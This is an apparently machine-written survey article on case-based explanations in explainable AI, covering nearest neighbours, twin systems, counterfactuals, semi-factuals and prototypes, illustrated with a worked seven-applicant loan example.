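# Counterfactual, semi-factual and criticism explanations in case-based reasoning

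## What does it mean to explain a prediction with another case?

A case-based explanation accounts for a model's prediction by showing another case. For example, when a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant might be shown an earlier customer with much the same finances whom the bank also turned down. The practice comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves new problems by looking up old ones. Since 1999 researchers have also used it to explain models that work in quite different ways. The most similar case and the most typical case are the obvious ones to show, but both explain less than they seem to, and researchers have turned to counterfactuals, semi-factuals and criticisms instead.

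### Reasoning from cases

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) gave the description that later surveys repeat, in which a reasoner facing a new problem remembers a similar one and reuses what it knows about that earlier situation. In one of their examples, a physician examining a patient recalls another from two weeks before. In another, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan after recalling a company in similar trouble. They trace the idea in AI to Roger Schank's work on memory in the early 1980s. The first such system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts applied the idea to law, using precedents to build arguments for both parties to a dispute. The legal work comes closest to explanation, since a lawyer cites a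 case to persuade somebody.

A case-based system needs a store of past cases, called the case base, and a measure of how similar two cases are. Each past case has feature values and an outcome. The new problem is called the query. *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adds a vocabulary for describing cases and rules for adapting old solutions. It also describes the usual four-step cycle, in which the system retrieves the best matches, reuses their solutions, revises what does not work, and retains the new case for next time.

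For a yes-or-no decision, the cycle can be very simple. In *KLEOR*, a study of how to pick explanatory cases, Cummins and Bridge (2006) use the *k*-nearest-neighbour method, in which the *k* stored cases most similar to the query vote on its class, with closer cases counting for more. The cases that voted are the reason for the answer, so they also serve as its explanation.

### A bank with seven cases

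Suppose a bank scores each applicant's income and credit record from 0 to 10, and its model approves a loan if the two scores sum to at least 10. The query, Q, is an applicant with an income score of 4 and a credit score of 3, written (4,3). The sum is 7, so the model refuses the loan. The case base holds four refused applicants and three approved ones.

| Case | Income | Credit record | Sum | Outcome | Distance from Q |
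|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Refused | 1.00 |
| R2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Refused | 2.00 |
| R3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | Refused | 7.21 |
| R4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refused | 3.61 |
| A1 | 6 | 5 | 11 | Approved | 2.83 |
| A2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Approved | 5.00 |
| A3 | 9 | 7 | 16 | Approved | 6.40 |

The distance is Euclidean, the straight-line distance between two points on a sheet of graph paper:

$$d(x,q)=\sqrt{(x_{\text{income}}-q_{\text{income}})^2+(x_{\text{credit}}-q_{\text{credit}})^2}$$

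R1 has the same income score as Q and a credit score one point lower, so its distance from Q is 1. No refused case is closer, so R1 is the nearest like neighbour, the closest stored case with the same outcome as the query. The model's prediction changes at the decision boundary, the line where the two scores sum to 10.

The bank's model adds two numbers and compares the total with 10, so it would refuse Q even if R1 had never applied. If the model instead took a vote among Q's three nearest cases (R1, R2 and A1), it would also refuse the loan, and R1 would then be part of the reason.

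### Cases as explanations of other models

That gap between the model and the cases is normal today. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, survey the main way of bridging it, which they call a twin system. For example, a neural network might predict house prices accurately but give no reasons, so a case-based system runs beside it on the same data. The designer estimates from the network how much each feature counts and builds those weights into the case-based system's distance measure. When the network predicts a price, the case-based system retrieves comparable houses that sold for about that much.

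Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers, describing 21 distinct systems, that fitted this definition. The first date from 1999, when two groups arrived at the idea separately. A South Korean group tried several weighting schemes. In one, they set a feature to zero, recorded how far the network's prediction moved, and averaged the result over the training data. In Los Angeles, Rich Caruana and colleagues had a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, and they compared patients by its hidden-layer activations instead of the input features.

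A single set of weights may not suit every query. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, give the example of blood alcohol, which keeps rising for a while after a person stops drinking and then falls, so the effect of another half hour depends on how long ago they stopped. To find local weights for a query, they alter its features slightly, run the black-box model on each altered version, fit a linear model to the predictions, and use its coefficients as the weights for retrieval. For image networks, *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a related method that weights each neuron's activation by its connection to the predicted class.

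The explanation depends on how the distance measure weights each feature. In the loan example, the bank's model and the plain Euclidean distance both weight income and credit record equally. If the distance counted a point of credit record more than twice as heavily as a point of income, R2 would replace R1 as the nearest like neighbour, and the applicant would see a different precedent for the same decision.

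In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) argues that explaining a prediction with another case is a mistake unless the model is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to it. For any other model, he says, the explanation is unsound because it implies a procedure that the model does not follow, and sometimes it refutes itself. He cites earlier work on predicting reoffending in which, for 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features shared the predicted label. The loan example has a similar problem. The bank refused applicant R3, whose scores were (0,9), but the closest other stored case, A2, at distance 4.12, was approved, as was the next closest, A1. The nearest refused case is R1, at distance 8.06, and an explanation that cited R1 without mentioning A2 would be misleading.

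Replying to Dodge, Leake (2022) argues in *Case-Based Explanation* that a precedent's value depends on its purpose. If similar problems in a field tend to have similar solutions, a similar case can give some assurance about the answer, however it was produced. It can build trust in the system itself only if retrieval uses the same factors as the system. This distinction is fair, but R3 suggests that shared factors are not quite enough. The distance there weights the two scores just as the model does, yet the nearest case contradicts the decision. This happens because distance adds up differences whichever way they point, while in the model a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on the other.

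The question takes a new form with language models, because designers can now put past cases directly into the prompt. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models refund, warranty and claim requests under written policies, each beside three past cases that were near-copies of the request. When they changed only the recorded decisions from deny to approve, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved 39.1 percentage points more often. They detected no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models. When they removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved less often beside cases whose facts called for approval than beside cases whose facts called for denial, by 13 to 41 points. DeepSeek showed the same contrast when a guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Next to unlabelled cases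 such as a stay with no running water, it called the complaint a minor inconvenience. The facts of the precedents thus worked by contrast in these experiments, whereas a reader shown a precedent as an explanation will assume that it worked by similarity.

### What the nearest like neighbour leaves out

Even when the retrieval is sound, the applicant learns little from R1. Still, R1 is an actual case, so nobody need doubt that it happened, and Nugent and Cunningham point out that this form of explanation stays simple however complicated the model becomes. A retrieved case can also expose a mistake. Keane and Kenny show a network that reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images look like 6s but are labelled 0, which makes the source of the error obvious.

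The applicant who sees R1, however, learns that the bank treated a similar person the same way and has to guess which similarities mattered. Q and R1 have identical income scores and both have low credit-record scores, so the applicant can't tell whether income or credit record was the problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, notes that any two cases resemble each other, and differ, in endless ways, and that it is difficult to tell which of them matter. Aamodt and Plaza's physician is supposed to recall the earlier patient because of the symptoms and not the hair colour, but nobody else can tell that from the earlier case alone. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the model matched them by colour when it used shape.

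R1 also does not show what would have changed the decision. Q falls three points short of approval and R1 falls four short, so comparing them would not tell an applicant how many more points Q needed.

R1's refusal is not a strong argument for refusing Q, because R1 was a slightly worse applicant and a bank could consistently refuse R1 and approve Q. Cummins and Bridge illustrate this with a friend in a bar who says you are too drunk to drive and mentions someone convicted of drunk driving. If that person had drunk more than you, you can dismiss the example. It is harder to dismiss if they were of your sex and weight, had eaten as little, and had drunk less. Cummins and Bridge therefore want a case that lies between the query and the decision boundary. They report an experiment in which an expert preferred such a case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the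 nearest neighbour was identical to the query. Similarly, Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, hold that a system should select cases for their usefulness as explanations. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, note that several researchers have found that the most similar case alone may not be enough.

### Retrieved and generated cases

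If the explanatory case doesn't have to be the most similar one, it doesn't have to come from the case base either. It can be retrieved, meaning that it is a real stored case, or generated, meaning that a program builds a synthetic case by altering the query and running the model on the result. For instance, raising Q's income score from 4 to 7 gives (7,3), which the model predicts will be approved, though no applicant in the bank's files has those scores.

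Poché and colleagues prefer retrieved cases, which they call "natural" examples, because such cases are plausible by definition. A program that alters features blindly may propose something absurd. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) mention advice to earn a million dollars or to change one's gender. However, the data may not contain a suitable case to retrieve. Keane and Smyth compared cases with different outcomes in 20 widely used data sets, and in nearly all of the sets fewer than 1% of the pairs differed on only one or two features. Dodge adds that retrieval requires access to the training data and permission to show it, which a bank or a hospital may not have.

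In practice, generated cases are often better than stored ones. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, ran eight methods on seven data sets and collected about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals across all methods, most of which were generated. The loan example still uses stored cases where possible, because seven of them fit on a page and readers can check the arithmetic.

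### Prototypes

Unlike the explanations so far, which all start from a query, a prototype is a case chosen to represent a class or the whole data set. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai et al., 2024) suggests that a few typical approved applicants and a few typical refused ones would let a bank's staff understand the whole population. One of the paper's two selection methods, a variant of *k*-medoids, picks real cases to minimise the distance from each case to the nearest prototype of its own class. With one prototype for each outcome, the bank would get R1 for the refused applicants and A1 for the approved. R1 is also the nearest like neighbour of Q, but a different applicant could have a different nearest neighbour, while the prototypes would stay the same. Prototypes also give no hint of unusual cases such as R3, which has almost no income but an excellent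 credit record and looks nothing like R1.

### Names

The vocabulary grew up in several places at once, and the same thing often has two names or more.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Nearest like neighbour | Nearest hit, factual explanation, similar example |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | Nearest miss |
| Semi-factual | A fortiori case |
| Criticism | Critic |

The nearest unlike neighbour, the oldest form of counterfactual explanation in this field, is the stored case closest to the query that has a different outcome. *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* applies the phrase "a fortiori", Latin for "with stronger reason", to cases between the query and the decision boundary, because a past refusal of a better applicant makes the present refusal easier to accept. Cummins and Bridge use the terms "nearest hit" and "nearest miss", and Yampolsky and colleagues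 use "critic". Criticisms are unrelated to "critiquing" in recommender systems, where a user responds to a suggestion with feedback such as "like this, but cheaper".

A counterfactual is a case near the query with a different outcome, and people read it as "if only". A semi-factual is a case that differs markedly from the query, ideally on one feature, but has the same outcome, and people read it as "even if". A criticism is a case that the chosen prototypes represent badly.

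## What makes a case a counterfactual?

No case is a counterfactual on its own, only in relation to a query. A1 is a counterfactual for Q because the two applicants have fairly similar scores and the bank approved A1. For an approved applicant with scores of (6,6), A1 would be an ordinary precedent. The nearest unlike neighbour makes the relation exact. If *X* is the case base, *q* the query, *y*(*x*) the outcome of case *x* and *d* the distance, the counterfactual is

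$$x_{cf}=\underset{x\in X,\;y(x)\neq y(q)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;d(x,q)$$

Here argmin picks, from the stored cases that meet the condition beneath it, the one at the smallest distance.

Yampolsky and colleagues print this formula with an equals sign in the condition, *y*(*x*) = *y*(*q*), which would pick the nearest case with the same outcome, or nearest like neighbour. For Q, that is R1. The equals sign must be a misprint, because they describe in prose the closest point with a different label, and Poché and colleagues write the condition with ≠.

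The "outcome" of a case can mean either the model's prediction for it or its recorded label. Poché and colleagues compare the model's predictions for the two cases. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) takes the nearest training case whose recorded label differs from the prediction for the query, on the grounds that a training case is always realistic. The two rules can disagree when a model misclassifies some of its own training data. If the bank's files held a customer whom a loan officer once approved but the present model would refuse, Q could not learn from that customer's scores how to change the model's answer. This problem does not arise in the loan example, because the recorded outcomes there are the model's own.

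Case-based reasoning researchers knew about nearest unlike neighbours long before they made much use of them as explanations. They used these neighbours to find semi-factuals or to estimate confidence in a prediction. Poché and colleagues know of only one method that showed the neighbour itself as an explanation, Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR, which presented it alongside a semi-factual.

Q has three candidates, at distances of 2.83 (A1), 5.00 (A2) and 6.40 (A3), so A1 is its nearest unlike neighbour. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had scored two points more on income and two more on credit record. This gives the applicant more information than a comparison with R1 would. But A1's scores sum to 11, when 10 would have been enough, and the comparison doesn't show whether both changes were needed.

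### The cheapest change to the query

If the aim is to find out how little would have to change, there is no need to wait for a suitable customer to turn up in the files. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed computing the answer directly. They were looking for an explanation that a company could give without having to explain the inner workings of its model, and their example is also a loan: the bank refused an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have accepted the same applicant on £45,000. To find such statements they solve

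$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

In this formula, *x*ᵢ is the query, *x*′ is a candidate altered version of it, *f* is the model with learned weights *w*, and *y*′ is the output the applicant would like. The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for *x*′ and the desired output. The second is the distance from the query to *x*′, which measures the size of the change. The number λ sets how heavily the first term counts relative to the second. The same optimisation software that trains a model by adjusting *w* on fixed data can run this search by adjusting *x*′ with *w* fixed.

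For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes feature by feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD measures a feature's spread as the median distance of the cases from the feature's median. In the bank's case base, the median income score is 4 and the distances from it are 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, so the MAD is 2. For credit record it is 3. A one-point change in income therefore counts as 1/2 and a one-point change in credit record as only 1/3, because credit records vary more among the bank's applicants. Q needs three more points in total, and adding them all to the credit record gives the smallest weighted change, so the answer is (4,6), with a weighted total of 1.

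The search approaches this point in steps. Treat the sum of the two scores as the model's output and 10 as the target. With λ at 1, the best *x*′ has a credit score of 5.83, because closing the remaining gap would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the first term. With λ at 10, the score is 5.98. Wachter and colleagues keep raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target. A bank with a strict cut-off at 10 would have to aim slightly above it. They also start each search from several random points, since a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and they suggest offering the different solutions as alternatives. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) later made diversity part of the search. For Q, a diverse pair would be (4,6) and (7,3), each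 changing a different feature.

The choice of distance affects which counterfactuals a search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score, and then searched for the changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search gave race values such as 0.3, although the data allow only 0 and 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's to −1.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, it left the grade averages unchanged. It changed only the exam score for three students, and for the other two, both black, it also changed their race to white. These two counterfactuals show that the network's predictions depend on race. But Wachter and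 colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

### Close, sparse or real

There are now five possible counterfactuals for the same refused applicant.

| Counterfactual for Q | Features changed | Euclidean distance | MAD-weighted distance | Real applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
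| A1 (6,5) | 2 | 2.83 | 1.67 | Yes |
| A2 (4,8) | 1 | 5.00 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Generated (5.5,4.5) | 2 | 2.12 | 1.25 | No |
| Generated (7,3) | 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | No |
| Generated (4,6) | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | No |

The closest point to Q that the model would approve, by Euclidean distance, is (5.5,4.5), which spreads the three missing points evenly over both features. This makes a poor explanation for an applicant, who would have to raise two scores by 1.5 points each. The point (7,3) is further away, but it is sparser, meaning that fewer features differ from Q, and it is easier to put into words: "if only your income score had been 7". The difference in distance is larger among the real applicants, where A2, which differs from Q in one feature, is nearly twice as far from Q as A1, which differs in two.

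Closeness and sparsity conflict here largely because the Euclidean distance squares each difference, so one large change counts for more than two small ones. The MAD-weighted distance adds the differences without squaring them, which makes the sparse (4,6) also the closest of the five and leaves A1 and A2 tied. The conflict may also be milder in practice. *NICE* (2021) reports that, in extensive experiments on tabular data, sparsity and closeness were strongly correlated, and the main trade-off was between those two and plausibility, or how well a case fits the distribution of real cases. But a distance that favours sparsity does not guarantee it. Keane and Smyth cite tests in which the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' approach still changed more than four features.

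Plausibility is the hardest of the three to express as a formula. Wachter and colleagues noticed that their search is almost the same as the one other researchers use to fool image classifiers, where changes too small to see make the model classify a picture as something else. Such a picture is very close to the original but is not, in their words, from the "space of real-images". *CounterFlow* (2026), which generates counterfactual images, therefore drops the demand for the closest example and looks for one whose probability under the desired class exceeds a set threshold. For tabular data, many methods only keep each feature within a sensible range. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) argues that this misses relations between features. For example, a range check would accept a 25-year-old applicant with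 20 years of full-time employment.

### Keane and Smyth's method

Real cases are plausible, but they may not be close or sparse. Keane and Smyth try to get some of all three properties by reusing parts of real cases. They call a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the query on at most two features. In one of their examples, an 80 kg man who has drunk six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach is over the driving limit. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking the same amount over an hour and a half, which leaves him under the limit. A bad one is a woman who has drunk six and a half units over three hours after a full meal, because four features differ and it is unclear which of them mattered.

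The limit of two is a working assumption. Other researchers usually justify sparsity by the limits of human memory. Keane and Smyth prefer to cite psychology experiments in which people learning unfamiliar categories preferred items that differed on a single feature. They admit that nobody had specifically tested this for explanations of AI systems.

By this standard, good counterfactuals are rare in the 20 data sets that Keane and Smyth compared. The blood alcohol data had the highest share, but only 1.5% of its pairs with different outcomes met the standard. In 17 of the sets, the share rounded to zero. In a German credit data set with 20 features, 99.9% of the pairs differed on five or more features.

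These figures somewhat overstate the problem. The count treats two values as different unless they match exactly, which is too strict for features such as income. More importantly, a query needs only one good counterfactual. In the loan example, every pair differs on at most two features, so the limit has to be one. Of the 12 pairs of a refused and an approved applicant, only R1 with A2 and R2 with A1 pass. That is 17% of the pairs, but it gives four of the seven applicants a good counterfactual. When Keane and Smyth counted cases instead of pairs, and treated values within 2% of each other as equal, just over 20% of the cases in an abalone data set had a good counterfactual. In a liver disease data set, with a slightly looser tolerance, 4% did.

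Their method relies on the few good pairs that do exist. The idea is that such a pair shows which features are worth changing in that part of the data and which to leave alone. For Q it works like this:

1. Collect every pair of stored cases that have different outcomes and pass the test. Keane and Smyth call each pair an explanation case. The bank has R1 with A2 and R2 with A1, and the members of each pair differ only in credit record.
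2. Find the pair whose refused member is most similar to the query. R1 is at distance 1 from Q and R2 at distance 2, so the method uses R1 with A2.
3. Build a new case. Where the two members of the pair agree, keep the query's own value, and where they differ, copy the value from the approved member. This gives Q's income of 4 and A2's credit record of 8.
4. Run the model on the new case. (4,8) sums to 12, so the model approves it and it is a valid counterfactual. It happens to be identical to A2, because Q and R1 have the same income.
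5. If the model had still refused, or if a closer answer would be welcome, try the credit records of other approved applicants, starting with those most like A2. A1's credit record of 5 gives (4,5), which the model refuses. A3's gives (4,7), which it approves.

The result, (4,7), changes one feature and lies at distance 4, closer than A2 but further than A1. No applicant has those two scores together, but a real applicant has a credit record of 7, whereas the optimiser's answer, (4,6), uses a credit record that is not in the files.

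Keane and Smyth tested the method on five data sets, holding out a tenth of the cases at a time as queries. On average, about 11% of cases already had a good counterfactual. Steps 1 to 4 raised that to just over 40%, and step 5 raised it to just under 94%. In a set of 6,400 wines, the figure rose from 6% to almost 90% with 559 explanation cases. After step 4, the new counterfactuals were on average 1.2 times as far from their queries as the naturally occurring good ones, and 1.55 times as far in the liver data. After step 5, the average was 1.1. When both steps produced an answer and Keane and Smyth kept the closer one, the average distance was smaller than that of the naturally occurring good counterfactuals in all five data sets.

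This large gain in coverage does not come from loosening the standard, since every new case is constructed to differ from its query on at most two features. Keane and Smyth used distance as a proxy for usefulness and left user trials for later, so they did not test whether the counterfactuals explain anything to people.

### Later methods

The method's obvious weakness is that it depends entirely on one pair. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, generalised it to reuse the *k* nearest pairs and sorted the resulting candidates by similarity to the query. They also made the check in step 4 stricter. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the new case must now have the same outcome as the stored counterfactual it borrows from, not just any outcome other than the query's.

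On ten data sets, with *k* from 1 to 100, the new version found a good counterfactual for more than 80% of queries in every set once *k* was large enough. On average, it covered nearly twice as many queries as the 2020 method, and its counterfactuals were about three times closer and used about three times as many different features. Diversity still varied a lot between data sets. The counterfactuals changed only a quarter of the available features in a credit data set, but more than 80% in the abalone data. For Q, using the second pair as well would add no diversity, because both pairs differ in credit record.

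The old version covered 94% of queries in its first test, but it must have missed about half in the second, where the new version covered nearly twice as many. The second test was harder, with different data sets, a stricter check and a cap on the number of stored pairs. The 94% therefore depends on conditions that not every case base will meet.

Smyth and Keane also named the two families of method "endogenous" and "exogenous". Endogenous methods use only feature values that occur in real cases, while exogenous methods may use any value. An exogenous method can therefore suggest impossible changes, such as giving a house 2.32 bedrooms to raise its sale price.

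The algorithm that Brughmans and Martens introduced in *NICE* is also endogenous, but starts from the nearest unlike neighbour itself. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package, sets out the steps. The algorithm finds the most similar case that has the other outcome and that the model classifies correctly, which excludes the mislabelled customer in the bank's files. It then copies the neighbour's values into the query one feature at a time, keeping the best version at each round, until the prediction changes. The user chooses whether "best" means sparsest, closest or most plausible. For Q the neighbour is A1. Copying its income gives (6,3) and copying its credit record gives (4,5), and the model predicts refusal for both. Copying both features gives (6,5), which is A1 itself. The algorithm always has an answer, because in the worst case it returns the neighbour, but here it misses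 the one-feature change that Keane and Smyth's method finds.

Bayrak and Bach, in *When to Explain?*, by contrast, use only stored pairs. They argue that explanations built on synthetic data may be open to dispute in matters that affect people, animals or nature. Their system draws a circle around each stored case, with a radius based on the distance to its nearest neighbours, and pairs the case with any counterfactuals inside the circle. In an artificial data set of 1,000 cases, 502 had at least one. A query that resembles none of those 502 gets no explanation. Bayrak and Bach defend this by arguing that people need explanations for uncertain decisions, not ordinary ones. That seems right for a doctor reviewing many diagnoses but wrong for a loan applicant such as R4, whose scores sum to 2 and who may want an explanation more than anybody.

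The plain nearest unlike neighbour is also still used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes it as a baseline that NICE improves on.

### Other things being equal

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". The last condition matters because changing one variable can change another. The model would approve (7,3), but if the applicant raises their income score to 7 by taking on debt, and their credit score drops to 2, the sum is 9 and the model refuses them again.

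*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) states the assumption in logical terms. A set of features passes the test if *some* case that agrees with the query on every other feature gets a different prediction. Income alone passes for Q, and so does credit record alone. But one such case doesn't guarantee the prediction for any other case. The paper therefore proposes a stronger kind of explanation that lists which features must change, which must stay the same, and which may vary without affecting the result. If the bank also recorded each applicant's age but its model ignored it, the explanation would be that the model approves applicants of any age with an income of 7 and a credit record of 3. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally needed no more feature changes than those from popular methods that return a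 single case.

Even a guaranteed counterfactual is only a claim about the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. It is true that they would not have trusted the person otherwise, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, "if your income score had been 7, the model would have approved the loan" follows from the model's arithmetic. "If you earn more, the bank will lend to you" is a claim about the world, and it depends on the applicant's credit record and the bank's model staying the same in the meantime. "If you earn more, you are more likely to repay" is a different claim, and the model could be wrong about it.

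Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models. Counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their records, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. They also think it is extremely hard to build an accurate model of how variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, let alone explain it to a lay person. They concede that a doctor choosing a treatment might need a causal model.

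Keane and Smyth are less careful when they write that the good counterfactual in the drink-driving example gives the drinker information about causal dependencies and something to act on, namely to stop drinking for 30 minutes. But drinking six units over an hour and a half is different from drinking them in an hour and then waiting. Blood alcohol can keep rising for a while after the last drink, so someone who waits half an hour might be further over the limit than before. The advice can therefore be dangerous even when the model's counterfactual is correct. Advice on what a person could change, which the literature calls recourse, needs more than a counterfactual.

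### Five types of counterfactual

So far "counterfactual" has meant either a nearby case or an easy change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that the word covers five formally different things. Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties, or axioms, that one might want a method for producing counterfactuals to have. For example, the method always returns an answer, or the answer contains only values that the query does not already have. They then prove which axioms can hold together and exactly which methods satisfy each combination.

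The five types fall into two groups, necessary reasons and sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is something true of the query whose absence would change the outcome. A sufficient reason is something untrue or only partly true of the query whose presence would change the outcome. Amgoud and Cooper's definitions assume that each feature has a limited number of values, so the bank's scores here are whole numbers from 0 to 10.

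| Type | What it claims | Example for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | No case that lacks these values gets the query's outcome | None |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Changing exactly these values of the query, to anything else, changes the outcome | None |
| Global sufficient reason | No case with these values gets the query's outcome | Income 4 and credit record 8 |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | No case with these values gets the query's outcome, and the query has none of them | Income 10 |
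| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into the query changes the outcome | Income 7 |

An income of 10 is enough for any applicant, because the credit record cannot fall below 0. An income of 7 is enough for Q but not for every applicant, since the model would refuse one with scores of (7,2).

Q has no necessary reasons, so an example from Amgoud and Cooper illustrates them better. A program recommends an outing for a friend. It picks the beach whenever the weather is hot. It picks the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. Hot weather is a global necessary reason for the beach, because the program never picks the beach without it. For a friend who likes climbing but not skiing, mild weather is a sceptical necessary reason for the mountains on a mild day, because the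 program would pick the beach if the day were hot and the cinema if it were freezing. Mild weather is not a global necessary reason, because the program also picks the mountains for a skier in freezing weather.

The nearest unlike neighbour gives a credulous sufficient reason. Under Amgoud and Cooper's definition, any case that the model classifies differently from the query provides such a reason, which consists of the case's values that the query lacks. For A2, the reason is a credit record of 8. It is credulous but not sceptical, because the model would refuse an applicant with scores of (1,8). For A1, the reason is an income of 6 and a credit record of 5, which also meets the sceptical condition, but only because it fixes every feature. Amgoud and Cooper prove that all methods that minimise a distance belong to the credulous family, and they count Wachter and colleagues' method among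 them.

One of their impossibility results helps to explain why this family is so popular. No method can always return an answer, use only values that are new to the query, and guarantee that every case with those values gets a different outcome. Credulous reasons give up the guarantee and keep the other two properties. (A case-based system still needs at least one stored case with a different outcome, of course, and finding the nearest then takes one pass through the case base, whereas finding the closest point in the whole feature space can be computationally hard.)

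Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because one short statement covers every possible change. Their argument relies on earlier findings that people prefer concise explanations, and they did not compare the five types with users. Necessary reasons are likely to be rare when features are numbers. For Q's income to be a sceptical necessary reason, every other income score, including 0 and 5, would have to lead to approval.

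## What makes a case a semi-factual?

Case-based reasoning researchers were retrieving semi-factuals for years before they used the name. *Explanation oriented retrieval* (Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, 2004) recommended precedents that lie between the query and the decision boundary, and developed the idea for two medical decisions. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) illustrates it with an example from Doyle's later work, in which a system advises a hospital to discharge a patient with a moderate temperature. The system could cite an earlier patient whom the hospital discharged with the same temperature. Citing a patient discharged with a much higher temperature would be more persuasive, because if that patient could safely leave, the current patient surely can.

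This is an a fortiori argument, and it works in only one direction. A high temperature counts against discharge, so a precedent for discharge is stronger if the earlier patient's temperature was higher, and a precedent for keeping someone in is stronger if it was lower. *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005) reverses its drink-driving example in the same way. To persuade a friend that you are under the limit, you would cite somebody who was under the limit despite being lighter than you, having eaten less or having drunk more. Doyle and colleagues' system therefore needs an expert to specify, for each feature and each outcome, which differences make a precedent stronger. In Bridge and Cummins's illustrative curves, a precedent also loses value if it is too different from the query.

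In the loan example, the a fortiori case is R2, with scores of (6,3). R2 scored two points higher than Q on income and the same on credit record, and the bank still refused the loan. As long as a higher score never counts against an applicant, the bank could not consistently refuse R2 and approve Q. The other refused applicants don't support this argument, because R1 and R4 are no better than Q on either score, and R3 has a much better credit record but a lower income.

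Mixed cases like R3 are common when there are many features. For such cases, Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, adds a short text telling the user why the case is suitable and, sometimes, which aspects are not. For R3, the text would explain that the higher credit record strengthens the argument for refusing Q and the lower income weakens it. Doyle built such a system for bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, and tried it at a medical centre in Bakersfield, California. The trial took place because Doyle and Cunningham expected doctors to accept such systems more readily if they could see the basis for a recommendation (*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, 2006).

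The name "semi-factual" came into this work later. Aryal and Keane credit Kenny and Keane with reconnecting it to the literature in philosophy and psychology, where the term was already in use. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, place semi-factuals between factual explanations and counterfactuals. Research that draws on law still uses the older name, "a fortiori". Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, explain a classifier's decision by showing the user a graph of an argument game about how to classify the case.

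Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, think a fortiori and semi-factual explanations differ, even though the techniques for computing them are similar. They write that an a fortiori explanation has the form "because x is true, y must also be true". The loan example supports this distinction. "We refused a better applicant than you" is about R2 and defends the refusal as consistent, whereas "Even if your income score were 6, we would still refuse you" is about Q and only describes what the model would do.

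### Is "even if" a kind of "if only"?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether "even if" statements are counterfactuals. Nelson Goodman discussed them in 1947, using the example of a match that nobody struck. Someone who says "If someone had struck the match, it would have lit" affirms a connection between striking and lighting. The speaker can deny that connection, perhaps because the match was wet, by saying "Even if someone had struck the match, it still would not have lit." On this view, a semi-factual is the negation of a counterfactual, so the sentence about Q's income negates the claim that an income score of 6 would have been enough.

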